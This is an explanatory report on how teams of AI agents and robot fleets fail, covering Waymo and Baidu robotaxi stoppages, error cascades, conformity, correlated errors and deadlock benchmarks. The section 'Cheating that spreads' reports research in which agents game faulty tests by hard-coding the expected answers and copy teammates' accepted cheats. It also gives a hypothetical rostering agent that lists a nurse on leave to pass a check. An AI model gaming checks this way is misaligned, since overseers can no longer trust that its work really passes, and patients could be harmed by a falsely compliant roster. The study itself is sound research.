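Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars across the country. A hypothetical example shows how such a pool can fail suddenly. If each request takes two minutes, 70 assistants can answer 35 a minute. When 800 cars each ask once every two hours, they make about seven requests a minute, and nobody waits long. But suppose conditions change, and the same cautious rule makes every car ask for help after each five minutes of driving. Thirty-five answers a minute can keep only 175 cars moving. The other 625 are stopped at any given time, and each stop lasts about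 18 minutes.

SFCTA reports that the stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. At least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete, because it leaves out how the cars affected one another. The power cut was the shared cause, but these interactions made the failure much worse. Each request for remote assistance lengthened the queue for every other car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis also physically blocked others. Freeing them may require moving particular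 cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. A single Waymo car in the dark city would probably have received a quick answer from remote assistance and driven on.

Waymo has since changed its software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage. A manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars then "don't even need to reach out" at dark traffic lights. This should prevent a repeat of the same event, but it does less to protect against a different unexpected problem that makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

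### Other events with deployed systems

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours and that Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks later. Police cited a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). An article on the news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and that each followed its safety rule of stopping where it was, but it names no source for this. If this explanation is true, Wuhan was a common-cause failure, in which the lost connection stopped each car independently of the others. A rule that is reasonable for one car with a lost connection can block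 a city's main roads when a hundred cars follow it at once.

Two more events with Waymo's cars show how the categories differ. In November 2026, California banned the cars from freeways after some had driven into work zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). That is a fault in one system, which a test with one car and some traffic cones could in principle reveal. Earlier, on 4 July, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). This event is harder to classify because the cause could be poor planning of each car's charging, or cars holding one another up until their batteries ran down.

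At least one warehouse failure clearly came from interaction between robots. In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid at the grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, near London, and started a fire, according to the company. Central software directs those robots, so central coordination doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

None of these events involved a team of LLM agents running a grid, a roster or a freight network. Evidence of such teams failing comes mainly from simulations. In the simulations in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents that each represented one patient did worse at filling a simulated clinic's urgent appointments than one agent that handled every call.

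### What goes unreported

This record doesn't show that LLM agents are safe in these jobs, or that robotaxis are unusually prone to joint failure, because robotaxi failures are easier to see. They happen in the street, where bystanders can film them. If two agents in a control room work against each other for an hour and buy power the town didn't need, the only trace may be a slightly higher bill. Outsiders have just as little evidence about failures in freight, where C.H. Robinson's task count leaves out errors.

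Companies have not published full details of even very public failures. Waymo told California's regulator in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It first withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for doing so. At the city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. When Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August, the company had not published the cause of the failure there or the details of its fix, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

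These gaps carry over into incident databases. The summary in OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is AI-generated and gives no cause beyond a system failure. It also mentions no collisions, whereas 凤凰网 reported that several cars ran into the back of stopped robotaxis. A researcher counting interaction failures in such a database could not tell whether the Wuhan incident was one.

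Calculating a failure rate for groups of AI agents requires knowing how many times they fail and how many hours they run. Aviation collects equivalent figures, so the British panel could compare one bad flight plan with the more than 15 million that the same program had processed. Operators in utilities, hospitals and freight publish neither figure for groups of AI agents in a form that would allow the same comparison.

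## How does one agent's mistake spread to the others?

Most of the evidence on how errors spread between agents comes from experiments on exam questions, programming problems and simulated office work. These tasks are very different from control-room work, but researchers can see clearly how an error spreads because they know the right answers and can read every message.

Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, described six failure modes in their 2025 report.

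| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes the starting point for the next agent's work |
| Communication failure | A message loses information, or the receiver misreads it |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt a claim because others have made it |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what the others know or will do |
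| Mixed motives | Agents that each pursue their own target produce a poor result overall |

The last two failure modes can do damage even if no agent has made a factual mistake. In one invented example in the report, a retailer's stock agent and pricing agent receive the same forecast of a surge in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent orders a huge quantity while the pricing agent raises the price by 250 per cent, which eliminates the demand. Agents that share a calendar or a budget can conflict in the same way. The other four failure modes are ways for an error to pass from one agent to the next.

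### An error accepted as fact

A cascade can start with a mistake that a person would notice at once. In another hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart and predicts demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices. The production agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouse space in three states.

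Each of these agents responds sensibly to the figure it receives. The figure seems better supported as it passes between agents, because the production agent sees both a forecast and confirmed deliveries of materials, even though the deliveries are coming only because of the forecast. The mistake also becomes harder to undo once it leaves the company, because the manufacturer can cancel its own overtime but not the overtime its suppliers' agents have booked. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that some failures between different organisations' agents are beyond any one organisation's controls.

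Even rare errors add up along a chain of agents. Suppose each handoff has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error that nobody catches. A run with ten handoffs then has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, chance of having no errors, so about 18 per cent of runs contain at least one. To reduce that to 5 per cent, the error rate at each handoff would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent. A final check that caught three-quarters of the faulty runs would have about the same effect, but it would need to compare the result with something outside the chain, such as last year's sales.

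The calculation assumes that later agents never repair an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. For example, one verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the problem.

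Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so they could not measure how often teams catch their errors in time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares failures with successes. Its agents, built on models with downloadable weights, debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields over several rounds. The main analysis covered 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, and the comparison used 500 that ended with a right one.

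Even among the successful debates, 91 per cent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94 per cent of the failed debates and 37 per cent of the successful ones. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not corrected it. The equal rate of reasoning errors is more informative, because it suggests that successful teams are better at abandoning mistakes rather than more careful in their initial reasoning.

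### One word with two meanings

A message can also cause harm when its sender has made no mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine a city recovering from a power cut, in which a grid agent tells a public communications agent that a substation is "stable". The grid agent uses "stable" to describe a substation that is no longer about to set off further failures but is still too fragile for a full load. The communications agent interprets it as "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands of them switch on their appliances, which overloads the substation and causes a second, worse blackout.

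This example is invented, but researchers have tested what happens when messages between agents are faulty. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults to see how they affect a system. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including administering a website and repairing software. In most runs, a program between the agents withheld, delayed, altered or shortened one kind of message.

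Among the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 21 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble. The figure was 76 per cent when part of a message was missing, but zero when the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. A partial message is harder to notice because it looks complete, while a missing one tends to cause a visible stall. In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

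This kind of fault has a fairly simple remedy. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a check that looked for the required evidence and fetched it again if anything was missing. Success with incomplete messages rose from 56 to 100 per cent. The check wouldn't have helped in the invented city, though, because that message arrived complete. The designers would have needed to replace the word "stable" with something less ambiguous, such as a field for the maximum load the substation can carry.

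### Agreement that feeds on itself

If four agents endorse a forecast, a fifth may treat their agreement as evidence even if three of them only copied the first. In that case, the four endorsements are no stronger evidence than one.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured how easily this pressure changes a correct answer. Each of 23 models answered a question alone, then again with a prompt stating that several other models all agreed on a particular wrong answer. The models switched from the right answer to the group's wrong one on 23 per cent of general-knowledge questions, 55 per cent of hard science questions and 71 per cent of questions about obscure facts. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since a model has little basis for keeping a guess. But models also abandoned answers they had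 kept when one other model disagreed. When the group was unanimous, they switched on 15 per cent of those general-knowledge answers and 34 per cent of those science answers.

Models conform less on tasks they are good at. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models that reliably solved its tasks conformed only 10 per cent of the time, well below the 32 per cent that Solomon Asch measured in 1951 among people who compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group give wrong answers. All the frontier models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed, but mainly to answers that closely resembled their own. If that pattern holds for numbers, an agent that expects to sell 10,500 units is more likely to accept another agent's figure of 11,500 than one of 105,000. Gradual drift would then be a bigger danger than a single huge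 error, at least for agents that have their own estimate.

Researchers disagree about whether bigger models help stop mistakes from spreading. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that large models reach near-total consensus and correct few errors, while small ones stay more independent. Hussain and Nielbo found no relationship between a model's size and how often it conformed, but more accurate models conformed less on the general-knowledge and science questions. An agent's accuracy on the task therefore seems to predict how often it will conform better than its size does.

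Hussain and Nielbo show that telling agents to stand their ground, an obvious remedy, also makes them more likely to reject valid corrections. The most effective published method made models keep 8 percentage points more of their correct answers on general-knowledge questions, but it also made them 15 points less likely to accept a correction when the group was right. Asking models to reason step by step before answering improved both figures, but only on subjects where a model could work out the answer for itself. An agent can recalculate the flow on a power line this way, but it has to ask someone who knows whether a repair crew has left the depot.

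More agents don't necessarily help either. In the debates run by Pitre and colleagues, only about a third of groups that started with a wrong majority ended with the right answer. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents search documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75 to 36 per cent.

### Copies that fail on the same input

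Agents can also reach the same wrong answer without communicating. For example, three copies of one language model may all misread the same chart. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that shut down both Britain's flight-planning program and its backup.

Suppose three agents vote on whether it is safe to reconnect a power line, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. The benefit of voting shrinks quickly when the agents share errors.

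| Share of each agent's errors common to all three | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Half | 2.7% |
| All | 5% |

In the middle row, all three agents fail together 2.5 per cent of the time, and their separate errors add only about 0.2 percentage points. Even a hundred voters could not reduce the failure rate below 2.5 per cent. In the bottom row, three agents are no safer than one.

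Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the corresponding formula for two agents that check the same claim. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. For two agents that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, using different families would cut joint errors, where both are wrong, from about 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent. In the experiment, where error rates were higher, mixing families lowered joint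 errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with this method and raised them slightly with another. Buying the second agent from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard, and choosing a more accurate one may reduce joint errors more.

Other tests also show that models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, at 84 per cent against 90.5 per cent.

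*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70 per cent chance make the same "error" when it doesn't happen, even if they share no blind spot. Still, correlations this high mean that asking a second model gives little protection against a surprise. A safety check likewise gives little protection if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the agent it is checking.

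### Cheating that spreads

Agents can pick up bad methods as well as false beliefs from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the task, or cheat by making its code return the answer the test expected.

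When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of every submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permitted. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But agents can also learn a working method from the record, which may be why rejecting a cheat did not stop them from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before acceptance than after. With a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat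 and 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But how much agents cheat depends heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem in the same networks cheated. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass.

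In a hospital, a rostering agent might pass a minimum-staffing check by listing a nurse who is on leave. If a shared log marks that roster as accepted, agents for other wards could do the same. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A hospital could similarly compare each roster with the leave records before any other agent sees it.

### Which team structure contains errors best?

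In a fault-injection experiment by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams still completed 53 per cent of tasks when their messages contained faults, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3 per cent. The sequential team passed its work from planner to worker to verifier to a final decision-maker. The team called "flat", an unusual use of the term, had the same sequence but also sent the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gave the worker its task and received the evidence back.

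The advantage came from the extra route, which bypassed the final handoff of evidence. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment hit that handoff, so the choice of faults favoured the extra route. When a fault struck earlier, the structures' success rates differed by less than one percentage point. Some teams were also counted as failing despite giving the right answer, because success could require the right evidence to reach the decision-maker. The 3 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that a chain of agents nearly always gets the answer wrong after one bad message.

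A second route helps only if it carries sound information. When the fault affected every route in a follow-up test, neither the flat nor the sequential team succeeded in any of the 18 runs. Fetching fresh evidence from the source helped when a clean route to it remained, but passing on another copy of a corrupted message did not. Structure mattered more than the choice of model. Switching to the flat structure made 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs succeed, while switching models did so for at most 4.5 per cent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another fault-injection study, MAS-FIRE, in which structures with a feedback loop neutralised more than 40 per cent of the faults that made a simple pipeline fail.

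These experiments test how teams cope with damaged messages. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams perform better than a single agent. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and equal computing budgets. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent for three kinds of team on five of the six sets.

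| Task | Separate agents, outputs merged unchecked | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Software repair | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Step-by-step planning | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine their findings. The planning task was crafting objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages. With a larger budget, the team might have lost less.

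Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They used models from 2025 and earlier, and today's stronger models would pass that threshold on more tasks. The threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance in new cases.

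Kim and colleagues also used the amount of text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They report this as errors growing 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. The larger figures also did not help predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

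A coordinator that checks the agents' work can stop an error before it reaches the final result, but a mistake by the coordinator can mislead the whole team. Agents working as peers can compare their findings, but they can also persuade one another to abandon a correct answer. If the results carry over to power grids, reviewing 500 separate outage requests would suit a team, because a mistake about one request need not affect the next. Restarting a network after a blackout is more like the Minecraft task, because each reconnection changes what is safe to do next. A single planner with an independent power-flow check would therefore be a better starting point than a group of agents that each plan part of the sequence.

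## What happens when agents compete for the same slots, machines or budget?

Agents that have all their facts right can still fail as a group if they need the same bed, forklift or hour of computing time. Contention occurs when agents need more of a shared resource than is available. In a hospital, if ten surgeons each want one of eight operating theatres at nine o'clock, somebody decides who waits. A group of agents may have no one responsible for that decision. The agents can then block one another completely, or divide the resource so thinly that no task gets finished.

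In the simplest case, two scheduling agents see that ten o'clock is free on a shared calendar and both book it. The usual remedy is to make checking and booking a single step, so that the calendar rejects whichever request arrives later. But many tasks need two resources at once, and an agent can hold one while it waits for the other.

### Five vehicles and five aisles

Suppose a warehouse has five aisles arranged in a ring, each with room for one automated vehicle. Five vehicles each need to drive through two neighbouring aisles and leave. The first needs aisle 1 and then 2, the second needs 2 and then 3, and so on to the fifth, which needs 5 and then 1. If all five enter their first aisle at the same moment, each is blocked by the vehicle ahead and none can move.

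This is a deadlock, a standstill in which each agent waits for something another one holds. No vehicle has broken down or disobeyed an instruction. A deadlock requires four conditions at once: only one vehicle fits in an aisle, each vehicle keeps its aisle while it waits, nothing can force a vehicle out, and the vehicles are waiting for one another in a circle.

Edsger Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* describes the same problem using philosophers at a round table. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same time, each waits forever for the one on their right.

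### Why a fixed order prevents the circle

One solution is to number the aisles and require every vehicle to claim the lower-numbered aisle first. This changes nothing for four of the vehicles, but the fifth, which drives through aisle 5 and then aisle 1, must now claim aisle 1 before it enters aisle 5. If another vehicle is already in aisle 1, the fifth vehicle waits outside the block. That leaves aisle 5 free for the vehicle in aisle 4, and the others follow one by one.

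The rule works for any number of vehicles and aisles, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that some vehicles are waiting in a circle. Each holds an aisle and waits for one held by the next vehicle.
2. Because of the rule, each vehicle waits for an aisle with a higher number than any it holds.
3. The next vehicle holds that aisle and waits for one with a higher number still, so the numbers rise at every step around the circle.
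4. After a full circle the numbers are back at the starting aisle, which gives a₁ < a₂ < ... < aₙ < a₁. No number is smaller than itself, so the circle cannot exist.

The proof does not depend on how clever the agents are. Dijkstra used the same argument but called this kind of solution "so ugly" because the order is arbitrary. The method also requires an agent to know in advance everything it will need. Suppose a hospital's order is theatre, then surgeon, then recovery bed. An agent that has claimed all three and discovers that it needs a different theatre must release the bed and the surgeon before requesting it.

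A fixed order doesn't guarantee fairness either. One vehicle could wait indefinitely while faster ones keep going first, which computer scientists call starvation. Chandy and Misra point out that settling a conflict always means favouring one party, and that fairness requires the favoured party to change. A warehouse could do this by making a vehicle that has just used an aisle give way to one that has been waiting.

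Other rules also prevent deadlock. The warehouse could make vehicles claim both aisles in one step or neither, so that no vehicle holds one aisle while it waits for another. Or it could admit only four vehicles to the block at a time, which leaves an aisle free so that the vehicles can't all block one another. It could also let deadlocks happen and then break them. Software would record which vehicle each one is waiting for, look for a closed loop, and order one vehicle in the loop to reverse. A forklift loses little by reversing, but a surgical team can't give up its theatre halfway through an operation.

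### Language models at the philosophers' table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models avoid this trap. It placed five copies of one model around a simulated table. On each of up to 30 turns, every copy chose to pick up its left fork, pick up its right fork, release what it held or wait. In the simultaneous version, all five chose without seeing the others' choices for that turn, and in the main comparison they could not exchange messages.

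| Agent | Runs | Deadlocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 | 13% | 5–30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% |

No model did better than random choice, and four did clearly worse. Copies of one model that receive the same instructions and see the same situation tend to do the same thing at the same time, which causes the deadlock. Agents that choose at random rarely all reach for the same side.

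The samples are small and newer models have appeared since, so these rates can't be used to predict how today's models would behave. The study also defined deadlock strictly, counting a run as deadlocked as soon as every fork was taken and no agent held two, even though an agent could still have released its fork on the next turn.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested rule changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer. One round of messages before each action hardly helped, and 87 per cent of 30 runs deadlocked. In a single round, each agent can announce a plan but can't respond to the others' plans before acting. With three rounds, none of 20 runs deadlocked. Letting agents remember the last few turns made no detectable difference.

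An ordering rule also reduced deadlocks to zero in 20 runs. It told even-numbered agents to pick up their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left, so they could never all hold the fork on the same side. Prompting agents to sometimes wait a turn or two before picking up a fork prevented deadlock equally well, but the group then ate far less.

Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. The ordering rule is also proven to prevent deadlock as long as every agent obeys it, whereas the only evidence for three rounds of messages is the 20 runs. The messages also required four to five times as many calls to the model. The ordering rule produced about 0.73 meals per turn, compared with 0.56 for three rounds of messages, but the meals were shared less evenly, with some agents getting much more than others.

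Larger groups deadlocked less. With ten agents, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent, because a deadlock would require all ten to hold one fork each. This applies to agents in one big ring, whereas a warehouse with many vehicles usually has many small loops, each of which can jam separately.

Taking turns solved the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60 per cent of the turn-taking runs. Its agents chose to wait so often that time ran out, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted as deadlock even though there was no circular wait.

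### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Unlike the philosophers, patients, departments and customers want different things, and their requests are not equally important, so someone has to decide whose request comes first even when there is no standstill. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues studied how well agents do this when each works for a different person. They compared a coordinator with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The agents can exchange messages in peer-to-peer teams but not in silent teams.

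Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models from 2026 in 77 simulated scenarios, normally with 20 runs of each. The scenarios cover four kinds of shared resource. Researchers share an overnight computing budget, callers to a clinic compete for slots in a full calendar, and groups of colleagues or friends share a food order or a booking. Programmers share a merge queue, where software changes wait for automated tests before they can join the next release. They are releasing the 74 scenarios outside the merge queue as a public benchmark called MAMUBench.

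| Shared resource | Score | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |
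| Group booking | Bookings that respect one user's specific request | 88% / 44% | 75% / 37% |

The table covers peer-to-peer teams of two Claude models. Silent teams did much worse with the computing budget, at 7 and 2 per cent, and rarely respected the request in a group booking. The reasons for the gap and the remedies both differ by resource.

### A budget that runs out while nobody decides

In one computing scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), but their shared budget is 100 million. One researcher needs results for a launch review on Monday, while another mentions that Friday would be fine. An agent that read all four requests could easily see which jobs to postpone.

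But every job starts automatically, so an agent that does nothing still uses up the budget. With the settings Paliskara and colleagues published, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, and each takes 15 hours. The budget would run out after just over five hours, with every job about a third done.

Many agents took no action that affected the jobs, especially in large teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took at least one such action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. People in groups can behave similarly when each expects someone else to make an unpleasant decision.

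Teams always did better with a leader, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. A leader told to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. That comparison is not quite fair, because every leader's instructions warned against equal shares, while the coordinator's ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the leader's instructions might have done just as well.

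In the merge queue, clear priorities seemed to matter more than having a leader. In the hardest scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes of testing but only 105 were available, so one had to miss the release. Adding a leader without guidance lowered the score from 65 to 38 per cent with Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 per cent with Sonnet 5. When Opus 5 agents had no leader but were given the release manager's order of priority, they reached 97 per cent. Sonnet 5 agents reached 95 per cent, but only when they were also told to drop the last change in the list. The tests of these remedies had about five runs per scenario, so their results are less certain than the main ones.

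### Requests that arrive after the decision

In the group bookings, one user makes a request that affects the others. In one scenario, four colleagues share $92 for dinner. One of them has coeliac disease and asks the group not to buy the expensive certified gluten-free dishes, because two cheaper gluten-free sides are enough. A plan that respects this request costs $91.90. Nine of the 25 scenarios concern safety, such as one in which a user must eat early because of a medication schedule.

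Across four models, the agents sent a message about the request to the agent that would place the order in 94 to 99 per cent of completed bookings. But that agent received messages only at its next turn, and in a third to a half of bookings it placed the order before receiving the request. When that happened, the group respected the request in 19 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with 56 to 68 per cent when the request arrived in time.

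Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with different remedies, and with no change as a baseline. For Opus 5, 46 per cent of reruns succeeded with no change, and 47 per cent succeeded when only a designated leader could place the order. The success rate was 73 per cent when the booking software refused orders from agents with unread messages. For Sonnet 5, the same check raised the rate from 30 to 62 per cent.

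A hospital's scheduling system could require an agent to read any new messages from the ward and the supply office before moving an operation. This check is simple because the system only has to confirm that the agent has received the messages, without interpreting them.

### A clinic with no free appointments

The clinic is the scenario closest to real scheduling work. Urgent patients call during the morning, but the calendar is full. In one case, six patients take the blood thinner warfarin and need a blood test that day. To fit an urgent patient in, an agent has to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient in its place, and find the displaced patient a new time. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents.

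Teams struggled most when a patient's details arrived over several calls, sometimes from a relative. The gap was largest with GPT-5.6-sol, where the team succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the coordinator 93 per cent. When each patient gave all the details in one call, the figures were 93 and 97 per cent.

Missing information was only part of the problem. When Opus 5 teams failed to see a patient with scattered details in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact in 80 per cent of cases. The agents often avoided displacing anyone. Opus 5 tended to book the urgent patient on a later day, while Sonnet 5 tended to offer a waiting list, advice on self-care or the emergency department.

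Messages did not help here either. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time without them and 70 per cent with them. All the agents could read and write the same patient notes, so they could still share facts without messages. A good shared record may be more useful to a hospital than a chat channel between its agents.

Three instructions, given to every agent, closed the gap:

- Do not send an urgent patient to any alternative to a same-day appointment.
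- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book the appointment before ending the call.

Success rose from 71 to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, compared with 84 and 74 per cent for their coordinators, which did not receive these instructions. A well-instructed team can therefore beat a less well-instructed coordinator, but it is unclear which would do better if both had the same guidance. Writing the instructions also required knowing how the teams were failing, which a hospital might learn only after its agents had failed patients.

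### When a hierarchy helps a factory

In a factory, a decision about one job changes which machines are free hours later. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DESBench, a simulator for comparing ways of organising agents in such a factory. It has one agent for the plant, one for each of five areas and one for each of twelve cells, which are small groups of machines. Ten jobs have to pass through a series of cells.

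Agents act only when an event requires a decision, such as a job arriving, a machine breaking down or a delivery reaching its destination. Jobs take time to travel between cells, machines need setting up, and a job has to wait if the next cell's storage is full. Energy use and other quantities are also limited. A decision may not break one of these limits until much later, when several jobs reach the same place.

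DESBench keeps the factory the same and changes who decides where jobs go. Under central control, the plant agent assigns each job directly to a cell. In the hierarchy, the plant agent chooses an area, the area agent chooses a cell, and the cell has to accept. With bidding, cells compete for jobs and can refuse them. With local autonomy, a cell can refuse a job, and the area agent tries to place it in another cell before asking the plant agent. The table gives averages over three language models and two software frameworks, with 30 runs for each combination.

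| Structure | Jobs finished, of 10 | Total lateness of finished jobs | Limit violations | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 9.8 | 250 | 32 | 3% |
| Hierarchy | 8.9 | 141 | 52 | 20% |
| Bidding | 9.5 | 148 | 55 | 9% |
| Local autonomy | 5.2 | 68 | 24 | 68% |

Finished jobs were much less late under the hierarchy than under central control, but the hierarchy broke more limits and more of its runs stopped early because of a deadlock or a lack of progress. Part of the lower lateness could come from leaving difficult jobs unfinished, but with Gemini 3 Flash the hierarchy finished almost every job and still cut lateness from 248 to 144. Wang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's violations to delays and poor alignment between levels. For example, the plant agent might choose an area that looks quiet just before the only suitable cell there fills up.

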